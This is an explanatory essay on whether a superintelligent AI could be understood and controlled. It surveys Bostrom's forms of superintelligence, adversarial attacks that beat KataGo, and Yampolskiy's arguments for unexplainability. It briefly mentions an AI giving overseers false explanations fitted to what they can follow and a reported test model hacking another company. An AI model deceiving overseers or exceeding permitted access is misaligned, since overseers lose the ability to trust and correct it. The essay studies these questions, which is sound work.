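# Whether a superintelligent AI could be understood and controlled, and what it would mean for it to direct itself

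## What the question asks, and what superintelligence means

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Nobody has built one, though several companies are trying to. The prospect raises two questions that people often conflate. The first is whether humans could still understand such a system, and correct or stop it when it went wrong. The second is what it would mean to call the system self-directing when people designed it, trained it and keep it running. These questions are separate because a system might outperform its overseer (the person or institution meant to understand, judge and correct it) in every field and still do only what the overseer asks, while a system that pursued its own goals might be no more intelligent than a capable person.

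### Good's machine and Bostrom's three forms

The usual starting point is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), by the British mathematician I. J. Good. He drafted it in 1963 and revised it in 1964, and citations date it to 1965 or 1966. The paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964* reprints the passage.

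Writers who quote Good's definition do not always include his condition. CBS News left it out in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, from September 2026. The condition is more interesting here because Good supposed that the machine would tell people how to control it, rather than that they would work it out for themselves. That plan needs a machine that answers willingly and truthfully, and people who understand the answer well enough to act on it. It also looks somewhat circular, since people would already need a fair amount of control over the machine to rely on its advice about controlling it.

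The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined superintelligence twice, and only the second definition allows a collective to qualify. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people in nearly all fields, from creative work in science to wisdom and dealing with others. He left open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do badly at some things any person can do. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Under this definition, a collective can qualify if it vastly outperforms every cognitive system that exists now,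 which today's firms and states do not.

Both versions concern only performance and do not mention goals. The 2014 book allows that a collective could meet the definition and still be so wrong about a few of the biggest questions that it destroys itself.

The book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A *speed* superintelligence does everything a human mind does, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it would read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds anything that exists now. Bostrom imagines a planet with Earth's technology and a million times its population, where some 700,000 people of Newton's or Einstein's calibre would be alive at once. A collective might be a set of separate services rather than an agent. A *quality* superintelligence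 is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better in the quality of its thinking, by a margin comparable to the one between people and chimpanzees or dolphins.

Increasing a mind's speed has different effects from increasing the number of minds. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group post on this chapter of the book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a little faster than one. A collective needs work that can be divided, and its members have to spend time and effort communicating.

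The differences are even larger for an overseer. People can record a fast mind and replay it slowly, and every step they see will be one that a human could have taken. But if the mind runs ten thousand times faster than a human, replaying one day of its thought at human pace would take about 27 years, so the overseer could check any chosen stretch of the reasoning but never all of it. Investigators can similarly study a collective part by part, reading what each member received and sent on. They can understand each part but may still miss how the parts produce the result together.

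Only the quality form of superintelligence raises the possibility of thoughts that people could not have however much time they took. Bostrom argues for taking this possibility seriously by pointing to animals and to particular human deficits. Elephants and whales probably have brains with more raw computing power than ours, and highly organised ant colonies have many members, but none of them has anything like human language. Some people with otherwise normal minds cannot recognise a simple tune. Bostrom infers that specific mental faculties matter as well as processing power, and that there may be faculties no human has. This is an argument by analogy from differences below the human level to differences above it, which nobody has been able to observe.

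Bostrom also argues that any of the three forms of superintelligence could in time develop the technology to create the others. An overseer who was comfortable with a fast but humanlike system would therefore still need to know what it was building.

### Whether intelligence is one scale

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* that intelligence can't be ranked on a single scale, as talk of exceeding human intelligence seems to assume. He says nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, because zoologists measure many kinds of cognition separately and have no measure that covers them all. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person can do, and a calculator is far better than people at arithmetic. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept and that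 future AI systems will be different from people without being superior to them.

He is probably right about the ladder, but the definition does not need one. If *hᵢ* is the best human performance in domain *i* and *aᵢ* is the system's, superintelligence requires *aᵢ* to exceed *hᵢ* by a wide margin for nearly every *i*. The comparison is made separately in each domain, so nobody has to add up the scores or convert skill at chess into skill at diplomacy. The question of who is smarter may have no answer when each side is ahead in many domains, but it has one when one side is far ahead in almost all of them. For example, we can say that people outperform squirrels at most things people care about, despite the squirrel's memory for acorns.

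Kelly has another argument, which this reply does not answer. He holds that engineering always involves trade-offs, so a mind built to do everything will do each thing less well than a specialist. He points out that machines collectively beat human bodies at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. His claim about minds is an empirical prediction about what people will manage to build, and he made it before general-purpose language models existed. It is also weaker than it looks, because a superintelligence would have to beat only people, not the best specialised tool in each domain, and it could use those tools itself.

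What does survive, I think most readers of Kelly would agree, is a worry about the words "virtually all" and "of interest".

Someone has to choose which domains count, and two people who choose differently can disagree about whether the same system is superintelligent.

### Superhuman play with a hole in it

Even within a single domain, an AI can outperform humans in some situations but not others. The best-documented case is KataGo, a free program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes likely moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses those estimates to look ahead. Training adjusts the network to match what the search found and to predict who won. KataGo plays far better than any human professional.

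In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat the Go AI KataGo. The program played against a frozen copy of KataGo, could query the copy's network while planning, and learned only from its own side of the games. The first version won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The researchers blocked that tactic and trained the program again. The new version got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a search setting that makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It also won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour a move on good consumer hardware. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

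The program that beats KataGo is bad enough at Go that amateurs beat it. KataGo beats those amateurs, so no single ranking of Go strength can represent all three results. The program's strategy doesn't depend on machine precision. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

Repair has proved difficult. In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its practice games, 0.08%, from positions of this kind. The original adversary all but stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the repaired program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences:

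| Defence | What a newly trained adversary achieved |
|---|---|
| More practice from hand-made ring positions | Won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even with deep search |
| Nine alternating rounds of attack and repair | Won 81% of games at a moderate search setting, using under 5% of the defended program's training compute |
| A different type of neural network | Beat it with the same kind of ring attack |

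Each defence that trained on known attacks worked against those attacks but failed against new variants, although people find the variants about as easy to handle as the originals. Since changing the network did not help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from training the system on games against itself.

These results cover only one game, and Wang and colleagues grant that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable and that much more training of this sort might make an attack impractical. But they show that a system can far exceed people on average and still fail in positions that a beginner would handle, so "superintelligent" does not imply "without exploitable weaknesses". It is encouraging for an overseer that people could understand this flaw in a system that outplays them, once somebody had found it. But an overseer could also miss such a flaw. KataGo had been public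 since 2019 and professionals used it for analysis, yet as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the flaw before they trained a program to look for it.

### Where systems stand in late 2026

Experts do not agree that any existing system is superintelligent, and they disagree about how far off one is. Max Tegmark of MIT told CBS News in September 2026 that "we're getting so close to being outsmarted", while Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said that today's systems are "nowhere near matching or exceeding the general capabilities of humans". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects superintelligence within one to ten years. CBS News also reported that an AI model OpenAI was testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The incident shows considerable ability in computer security, but it is much weaker evidence about general capabilities, which Mitchell was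 discussing. Part of the dispute is about what counts as superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, uses the term for a system that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Tegmark says a cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion people together would certainly count.

### What "beyond understanding and control" could mean

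"Understood and controlled" covers at least two things, and neither guarantees the other. Meteorologists understand hurricanes fairly well but cannot steer them, and riders control horses without knowing how a horse's brain works. Good's condition linked the two, because his machine was supposed to provide the understanding people needed to control it. But an argument that people would lose one does not by itself show that they would lose the other.

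Each half then divides further, and much of the disagreement in the literature comes from people defending one claim against critics of another.

Understanding a superintelligent AI could be impossible in principle or only in practice. If its reasoning used concepts that no human mind could hold, more staff and better tools would not help. If it reasoned in ordinary steps but produced 27 years' worth of them for every day of operation, overseers with today's time and tools could not follow it, though the obstacle might shrink as the tools improved. An argument from sheer quantity therefore supports only the claim that understanding is impossible in practice.

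How many decisions the claim covers also matters. It is easy to believe that people will be unable to follow some of a superintelligence's decisions, and this is arguably true of strong Go programs now. The claim that people will be unable to follow any of them is much stronger and presumably false, since they could follow a simple decision such as booking a train ticket. For safety, the interesting claim lies between these two and concerns decisions where a mistake would be grave or irreversible. An overseer who could follow 99% of a system's decisions would be in a poor position if the remaining 1% included all of those.

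Finally, a claim may concern every possible design or only designs built the way today's are. Current language models acquire their reasoning through training; their developers do not write it. The developers set up a network with billions of adjustable numbers and have it predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the numbers in the direction that would have improved those predictions. Later training rewards answers and completed tasks that people or automatic checks rate highly. The model's reasoning is whatever the final numbers compute, so its developers have to investigate it afterwards, much as outsiders would.

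So the opacity of present systems is some evidence about future systems made the same way, but little evidence about a superintelligence assembled from parts that engineers already understood, if anyone could build one. A claim about every design needs an argument that does not depend on training, and the best-known candidate is a mathematical theorem about containing programs in general.

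## Whether some of its reasoning would be incomprehensible in principle

The theorem about containing programs concerns control. Other arguments are meant to show that humans could not understand some of a superintelligence's reasoning, whatever its design. These arguments are hard to assess without first defining "understanding".

People use the word "understand" for at least four abilities: predicting what a system will do next, predicting where its actions will lead without knowing what they will be, explaining a particular decision after the system has made it, and knowing the internal mechanism that produces its decisions. People often have only some of these abilities. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, knew its mechanism because they had written it, and they had good reason to expect it to win most games, but they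 could not foresee its moves. A grandmaster who had never seen the code could often explain one of those moves a minute after Deep Blue played it.

### Predicting the moves and predicting the result

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once proposed a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on the AI safety reference site Arbital, quotes Vinge's account and uses chess to explain the difficulty. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making the move you predicted. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue cannot predict all of its moves.

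In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy extends this to superintelligence with a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as intelligent as the system. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions. Yampolskiy repeats the proof in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) as part of a longer argument about control.

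The proof establishes only that there would be at least one decision nobody foresaw. It doesn't show how many decisions would surprise people or whether those would be the important ones. It also covers only prediction by unaided thought. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* includes the qualifier "without machine aid" because anyone with a copy of Deep Blue's code and enough time could compute its next move exactly. They could then play as well as Deep Blue, but only by using its code. An overseer might similarly predict a system's decisions by running a copy of it in a simulated situation, or by having it announce its plan before acting, provided that the copy behaves like the original and the announcement is honest.

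People may be able to understand a decision that they could not have predicted, just as students can follow proofs they would never have found. Yampolskiy argues for unpredictability and incomprehensibility separately.

Predicting a result takes much less knowledge than predicting the steps that lead to it. In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to predict their moves differently, so he would guess that either player would choose the move that looked best to him. His belief that Kasparov is stronger affects only his prediction of who will win. He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can confidently predict where the trip will end without being able to predict a single turn or even knowing where it started.

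One reader of the post objected that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path to a predictable end, though nobody considers gravity intelligent. An example from Arbital helps answer this. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you give each a probability of 5%. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and may well beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you should suspect that it found something you missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. You can work out where a pinball will finish from the odds of each bounce alone, but to predict how a game against Deep Blue will end, you also need to know that it selects its moves to win.

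The extra knowledge Yudkowsky's passenger needs is that the friend wants to reach the airport, plans competently, and knows the city. If any of these is wrong, so is the prediction. KataGo's goal was known, but the forecast that it would beat a bad player failed when that player was a program trained to exploit it. Even a correct prediction of the result may leave out something an overseer cares about. The passenger knows that the car will get to the airport, but not whether it will run a red light on the way. Yampolskiy makes the same point about AI systems. He argues that there are countless routes to any desirable state of the world, and he thinks most of them have harmful side effects.

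Some writers think that quite a lot would remain predictable. Yampolskiy quotes a reply to Vinge in which Bostrom argues that we could use economic reasoning to predict some of the behaviour of competing superintelligent agents, and that knowing their builders' values would help us predict much about the resulting world. Yampolskiy also quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who adds that the laws of physics would still rule out some futures. Bostrom's argument from values assumes that the builders succeed in passing their values on to the agents, which is one of the main points in dispute.

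### Understanding without mechanism, and mechanism without understanding

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described how people predict the behaviour of things whose workings they do not know. They can take the *physical stance* and use an object's material make-up and the laws of physics. They can take the *design stance* and assume that the object will work as its makers intended, as people do with an alarm clock. Or they can take the *intentional stance* and treat it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, then predicting that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. A chess computer was one of Dennett's standard examples. Its opponents cannot compute its electrical states, and few of them have read its code, so they ask what a good player who wanted to win would do.

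Some critics say that explaining a language model's behaviour in terms of beliefs and goals adds nothing, because the model only predicts the next piece of text. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) replies that most people accept explanations of human behaviour at several levels, so that an account of someone's reasons can stand beside an account of their neurons. A critic who rejects this for language models has to explain what makes people different. Predicting text can also be a reasoning task in itself. To correctly and reliably complete many arguments of the form "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a system has to do something that tracks the logic. This is a good defence of using both levels of explanation, but it does not help anyone tell whether a particular explanation in terms of beliefs and goals is correct.

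The intentional stance predicts behaviour from an assumed goal, which is its weak point for an overseer. An overseer who has the goal wrong will make confident but wrong predictions. Different goals can also produce the same behaviour for a long time. A loyal employee and one waiting for a better offer, for example, may do identical work for years.

The reverse, knowing the mechanism without understanding the system, is normal for neural networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this using neuroscientist David Marr's three levels: what a system computes and why, what procedure and internal representations it uses, and how the hardware carries out the procedure. Researchers can know every number in a network and every multiplication it performs, which gives them essentially everything at the hardware level.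 They can also repeat any experiment exactly and alter any part at will, which biologists generally cannot do. But they usually do not know the procedure. Interpretability researchers try to recover it by examining the model's internal computations, so that they can explain its behaviour.

Anyone with the file of numbers would know a superintelligence's mechanism in this low-level sense. The claim that nobody could understand it is therefore serious only if it means that nobody could explain its decisions.

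### Yampolskiy's two claims

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, makes the most explicit case that some of a superintelligent AI's reasoning would be incomprehensible in principle. By *unexplainability* he means that certain decisions of an intelligent system have no explanation that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. By *incomprehensibility* he means that no human could completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of certain decisions. Read strictly, these are almost the same claim, but he argues for the first from what an explanation has to leave out and for the second from the limits of the person receiving it.

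The argument for unexplainability runs roughly as follows:

1. A large network's decision depends on an enormous number of factors, up to billions.
2. An explanation that reports all of them is just a copy of the network, which no person can follow.
3. An explanation short enough to follow has to leave some of them out.
4. An explanation that leaves out factors that contributed to the decision is not fully accurate.
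5. So no explanation of such a decision is both fully accurate and comprehensible.

Yampolskiy's example is a mortgage lender that uses a neural network to approve or refuse loans based on a hundred descriptors of each applicant. Listing all hundred descriptors and the network's weights would not help the applicant. The system could instead name the one or two most important descriptors, but the rest also contributed to the decision, which might have been different without them.

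The fourth step is doubtful. Suppose the system simply adds up points and approves anyone with a total above zero. A recent bankruptcy and a very low income take 80 points off one applicant's total, and the other 98 descriptors could add at most 60. "The bankruptcy and the low income decided the result" is then short, easy to understand and exactly true, because nothing in the other 98 could have changed the result. If those 98 could have added 100 points, the same sentence would be misleading. A real network combines its inputs in more complicated ways, so it is harder to check whether two factors decide a case, but an explanation that leaves something out can still be accurate, depending on what it claims.

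### The counting argument

Yampolskiy also makes a more general argument that does not depend on neural networks. He says a useful explanation must be simpler than the complete model but keep all the information relevant to the decision. Explaining is therefore a form of lossless compression, like zipping a file so that the original can be restored exactly. One can encode any decision, together with the data and model behind it, as a string of ones and zeros, but some strings cannot be compressed.

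The mathematics is simple. There are 2ⁿ different strings of *n* bits. Say that somebody has shortened a string by 10 bits or more if they have a program of at most *n* − 10 bits that prints it. A lemma in Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, gives the number of such programs. There is one program of length zero, two of length one, four of length two and so on, which makes at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 programs of up to *k* bits. With *k* = *n* − 10 that is 2ⁿ⁻⁹ − 1. Each program prints at most one string, so the share of strings that anyone could shorten by 10 bits or more is less than

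2ⁿ⁻⁹ / 2ⁿ = 1/512.

There are 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits but at most 2,047 programs of 10 bits or fewer, so fewer than 1 in 512 of these strings can be shortened by at least 10 bits. The same limit applies to strings of any length and to any compression method.

Rao applies the same ideas to AI models. He measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that reproduces its outputs, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. He then proves that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must give a different output for at least one input. If a much shorter program matched the model on every input, the model would be less complex than assumed. The proof is correct, but it guarantees little about how much the mismatch matters. If the model assesses mortgage applications, the explanation might be wrong about only a hypothetical applicant or about thousands of real ones,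 and the theorem doesn't show which.

He also claims that the complexity of an explanation grows exponentially with the number of inputs. To approximate a smoothly varying function, he divides the space of possible inputs into a grid and records one output for each cell. With ten cells along each side and the mortgage lender's hundred descriptors, the table would have 10¹⁰⁰ entries. A table that large would be unusable, but some functions have much shorter descriptions. A function that adds up the hundred descriptors, for example, can be described in one line. Whether a good explanation exists therefore depends on the function's structure as well as the number of inputs.

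This is also the main problem with the counting argument. It shows that nearly all possible strings are incompressible, but nearly all possible strings look like records of coin tosses. Yampolskiy needs the stronger claim that the incompressible strings include decisions worth making. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a reason to doubt this. A network does well on cases it has never seen only to the extent that it has found regularities in its training data, and regularities allow a shorter description. A network trained on randomised data may memorise the data but never learns to generalise. Yampolskiy considers a system that makes only decisions it can explain, and objects that those decisions would not always be the best ones. He may be right, but counting strings does not show how often the best decision would be inexplicable.

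The structure in useful decisions defeats the counting argument as a proof, but it leaves open whether any accurate explanation would be short enough for a person to understand. Training compresses the regularities of an enormous body of text into the network's numbers, and well-compressed data is hard to compress further, just as zipping a zip file saves almost nothing. A network could therefore be a compact summary of a very regular world and still be much too long for anyone to read.

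Length is a poor guide to comprehensibility. Rao assumes that a function's complexity equals the minimum mental resources someone needs to understand it, but as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet someone who knows them all may have no idea why a professional played a particular move. A telephone directory is easy to understand even though it is long and almost incompressible.

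### What a standard of 100% rules out

Both of Yampolskiy's definitions require 100% accuracy, and hardly any scientific explanation meets that standard. A physicist uses temperature and pressure to explain why a tyre gets harder when it warms up, and describing every molecule would make the explanation worse. Leaving out detail can also make a system predictable. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update by simple rules. They found that some automata can be predicted at a coarser level of description, even though the only way to learn their exact future is to run them.

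Nobody understands a company or a brain by this standard either, and Yampolskiy treats this as support for his argument. He notes that people cannot say how they recognise faces, and that in experiments, patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons had separated invented reasons for what they had just done. He concludes that unexplainability affects every sufficiently complex intelligence. But if it applies equally to the managers who used to decide on mortgages, it can hardly be what makes superintelligence a special problem. We hold managers to account even though their explanations leave out nearly everything.

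Yampolskiy writes that understanding something differs hugely from almost understanding it, so he would presumably answer that a small gap can matter a great deal. This is a fair point about safety, since an explanation that accounts for a system's behaviour in every case except the one where it disables an alarm is worthless to the overseer. But fixing that explanation requires accuracy about the alarm, not about everything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a slogan from the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob, that one can interpret a neural network only "at a given scale of precision", and they argue that the right precision depends on what the explanation is for. A guarantee that a critical system is safe needs much more precision than a rough attempt to steer it. For a superintelligence, the useful question is then whether explanations precise enough for safety would still be short enough for people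 to follow, which neither the counting argument nor Rao's theorem settles.

### Minds with more states than ours

Yampolskiy's arguments for incomprehensibility focus on the person trying to understand an explanation, rather than on the explanation itself. The most formal one uses the pigeonhole principle, which is that if you put eleven pigeons into ten holes, at least two must share a hole. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, and some possible minds have many more. A human mind therefore can't match each state of such a mind with a different state of its own, and Yampolskiy concludes that it could never fully understand the larger mind. For example, a mind with 10 bits of memory has 1,024 states and one with 11 bits has 2,048, so each state of the smaller mind would on average have to stand for two of the larger.

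The counting is right, but the argument assumes that understanding a thing requires a separate mental state for each state the thing can be in. A mechanical counter with enough digits has more possible readings than a brain has states, yet anyone who knows how to add one and carry understands it completely. They know a rule that covers all the readings, even though they will never represent most of them. People can also write things down, so the memory available to them is not limited to the brain. If the assumption were true, nobody could fully understand even another person of equal complexity without devoting every state of their own mind to the task.

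Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which states that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. If decisions are mapped onto conjectures and explanations onto proofs, some decisions will have no explanation. He concedes that this mapping need not preserve what the decisions are about. Another difficulty is that Gödel's limit would also apply to the AI system's own proofs, so a system that acted on an unprovable statement would have to rely on something else, such as evidence or a guess, and it could report that.

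His less formal comparison is probably more persuasive. Adults tell small children that babies come from a shop or a stork, because the true account would mean nothing to them. He expects the gap between a superintelligence and an adult to be at least as wide. He suggests that any concept that takes an IQ above 250 to grasp would be out of reach, since nobody has ever scored so high. The number does not mean much, because IQ tests rank people against one another, and no human population is large enough to include someone at 250, ten standard deviations above the average. The comparison with children could also support the opposite conclusion, since a five-year-old who cannot follow an account of DNA may well follow it at fifteen. A chimpanzee never will, and philosophers have long disputed whether our position is more like the child's or the chimpanzee's.

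### McGinn's closed minds and Deutsch's universal explainers

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks some questions are permanently beyond human understanding. He calls a mind *cognitively closed* to something if its ways of forming concepts can never extend far enough to grasp it. A monkey, for example, cannot form the concept of an electron, even with more time or better teaching. McGinn sees human minds as products of evolution with their own built-in limits, and argues that the relation between brain and consciousness falls outside those limits. On this view, the answer could still be natural and even simple, and another kind of mind, possibly a superintelligence, might find it obvious.

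The physicist David Deutsch disagrees, arguing in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are *universal explainers*, able to understand anything that can be explained. He reasons from the theory of computation, which holds that a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. If thinking is a kind of computation, a cleverer being can differ from us only in speed and memory, and people can extend both with tools. Deutsch compares believing in explanations we could never grasp, however much help we had, to believing in the supernatural.

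Part of Deutsch's case is hard to dispute. When Alan Turing defined computation in 1936, he modelled it on a clerk following fixed rules with pencil and paper. Given unlimited paper and time, such a clerk could carry out every step of any program, including a superintelligent one. Yampolskiy concedes that people belong to the same theoretical class of computer as a superintelligence "given infinite time". But a network with 500 billion adjustable numbers performs roughly a trillion arithmetic operations for each fragment of text it produces, so a clerk doing one operation a second without resting would need about 32,000 years per fragment.

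When the clerk had finished, they would know what the fragment was but would probably have no idea why. The philosopher John Searle made a related point in 1980 by imagining a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding any of the language. So the universality of computation shows that people could *reproduce* any reasoning, but Deutsch also needs the claim that they could *grasp* it, by holding enough of it in mind at once to see how the parts fit together. He argues for this from the record of human explanation, which started with food and shelter and now extends to the inside of stars. That record is impressive, but it includes only things that people managed to explain. McGinn can point to problems that have resisted philosophers for centuries, but it is hard to tell whether a problem is impossible for people to solve or just hasn't been solved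 yet.

*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) tries to make McGinn's side precise for AI. It assumes an observer with a fixed capacity, who can understand a decision only by breaking it into a chain of steps that each fit within that capacity. The paper claims that some strategies of a much larger system can't be broken down this way, so people could check that such a strategy worked without grasping how. It cites Move 37 as evidence, a move the Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first took the move for a mistake and later recognised it as decisive.

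This does not establish as much as the paper claims. The clerk's calculation is already a chain of trivial steps, and every program has such a chain. Some programs may have no chain that is short enough to read, or none whose steps mean something to the reader. Move 37 looks more like a move that people were slow to understand, since experts later came to see its value. The paper also maintains that as a model's predictions approach perfect accuracy, a fixed observer must find it steadily harder to interpret. That depends on what the model is predicting. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention an idealised pendulum, for which one equation and the starting conditions give every later position.

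The observer's capacity can also grow. Much of mathematics consists of packing long arguments into single concepts that people can use as units. Undergraduates now use calculus to solve problems that almost no sixteenth-century scholar could have solved, even though evolution has not improved the human brain since then. Ayonrinde has proposed expanding people's capacity deliberately by teaching them concepts that machines have learned. If that worked widely, it would be evidence for Deutsch's view, but each success would show only that people could understand one more concept.

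Ayonrinde and Jaburi side with Deutsch. Their *Principle of Explanatory Optimism* holds that people can understand the procedures by which neural networks generalise. They call it a conjecture, and argue that interpretability research cannot succeed unless it is true. That gives researchers a reason to proceed as though the principle were true, but it is not evidence for it. Nobody has disproved the principle either.

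### Proofs too long to survey

Mathematicians have for fifty years faced the difference between checking something and grasping it. The four-colour theorem holds that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. They supposed that some map needed five colours and showed that the smallest such map would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions. A computer then checked each arrangement and found that none could occur in that map, because one could always extend a four-colouring of some smaller map to the whole. Therefore no map needs five colours. The computer's part was too long to check by hand, and the computer scientist Richard Lipton, in *the four color theorem* (2009), still described the proof as one that a human could not check.

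In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted Appel–Haken proof changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. He wrote that a proof should convince a rational reader, be open to formal statement, and be *surveyable*, meaning that mathematicians can read it through and verify it themselves. He thought the Appel–Haken proof was not surveyable, because at the crucial point it relied on a kind of experiment, running a machine and trusting the output. He also asked whether anyone should believe a supercomputer's proof that ordinary arithmetic is inconsistent, if the proof were so long that no mathematician could follow more than its outline.

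Paul Teller replied that surveyability is a matter of degree and depends on the reader. Nobody rejects a proof because students find it hard to follow, so he saw no reason to reject one because professionals do. Secco and Pereira (2017) trace the debate back to Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments, and argue that some of the supposed problems turn out, on closer inspection, not to be problems.

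Tymoczko's worry about error now has a practical answer. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language and have a small program check every step, as they have done for the four-colour theorem, so they need to trust only the checker, which is short enough for people to read. They still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended and that the axioms and software are sound. If so, they can verify a result that nobody could survey, and they can check the machine-written proofs of 2026 in the same way.

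Verifying the proof of the four-colour theorem does not give anyone an overview of it. People understand the plan of the proof well enough to explain it in a paragraph, and with enough patience they could work through any single arrangement. But nobody can hold all the arrangements in mind and see a common reason why they all give the same result, and there may be no such reason. The proof is incomprehensible only because there are so many arrangements, which is the kind of incomprehensibility the previous section called practical, so it is not an example of a thought that no human could have.

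Every formal proof breaks down into steps that a student could check, so if a proof were incomprehensible in principle, the obstacle could not be a single step. It would have to be an idea that organised millions of steps for the system that found the proof, and that no human could form, however long they studied the result. McGinn's view allows for such ideas, but Deutsch's does not. The four-colour theorem is compatible with both views. People who could not form such an idea would have trouble telling a proof that depended on it from one that was merely long.

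Mathematics is the favourable case because a proof checker can make up for some of the missing understanding. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) examines institutions that rely on AI advice in areas such as military logistics and financial risk. It values mathematics for making assumptions explicit and showing where an argument fails, and warns that an explanation in fluent English can be persuasive without being valid. Yampolskiy worries that an advanced system could go further and fit a false explanation to what its listener can follow. A recommendation to move troops or sell bonds does not come with a formal proof. Even if an overseer finds the explanation clear, they still have to find out whether it describes how the system reached its decision.

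## How well people understand the systems that already surpass them

Computers have outplayed the best people at chess since 1997 and at Go since 2016, and in 2026 AI systems began to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. These cases give some evidence of how much people can learn from a system that surpasses them, at least within a single field. People have learned a fair amount from the board-game systems, but they are currently falling behind in understanding the mathematics AI produces, although they can often confirm that the results are correct.

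### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Like KataGo, it combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players lack, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

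The researchers assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity. If *z* is the list of numbers that one layer of the network computes for a position, and *v* is the direction for a concept, then the dot product *v·z* measures how strongly the concept is present. To find a direction, they took the continuation that AlphaZero's search ranked best and several that it ranked lower. They looked for a *v* with few non-zero entries that made *v·z* higher for the best continuation than for the others at each move. If a plan was meant to avoid something, they looked for a lower value instead. They used only positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero ranked different moves best, so that they would find concepts the program had learned late in training.

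Many of the candidates weren't useful because they represented familiar ideas or fitted only one position. To test whether a weaker player could learn each concept, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the final version's moves in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then tested novelty by extracting one set of basic patterns from AlphaZero's games and another from human games, using 17,184 positions for each. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns reproduced it more accurately than the human ones did, which removed 27.1% of the remainder.

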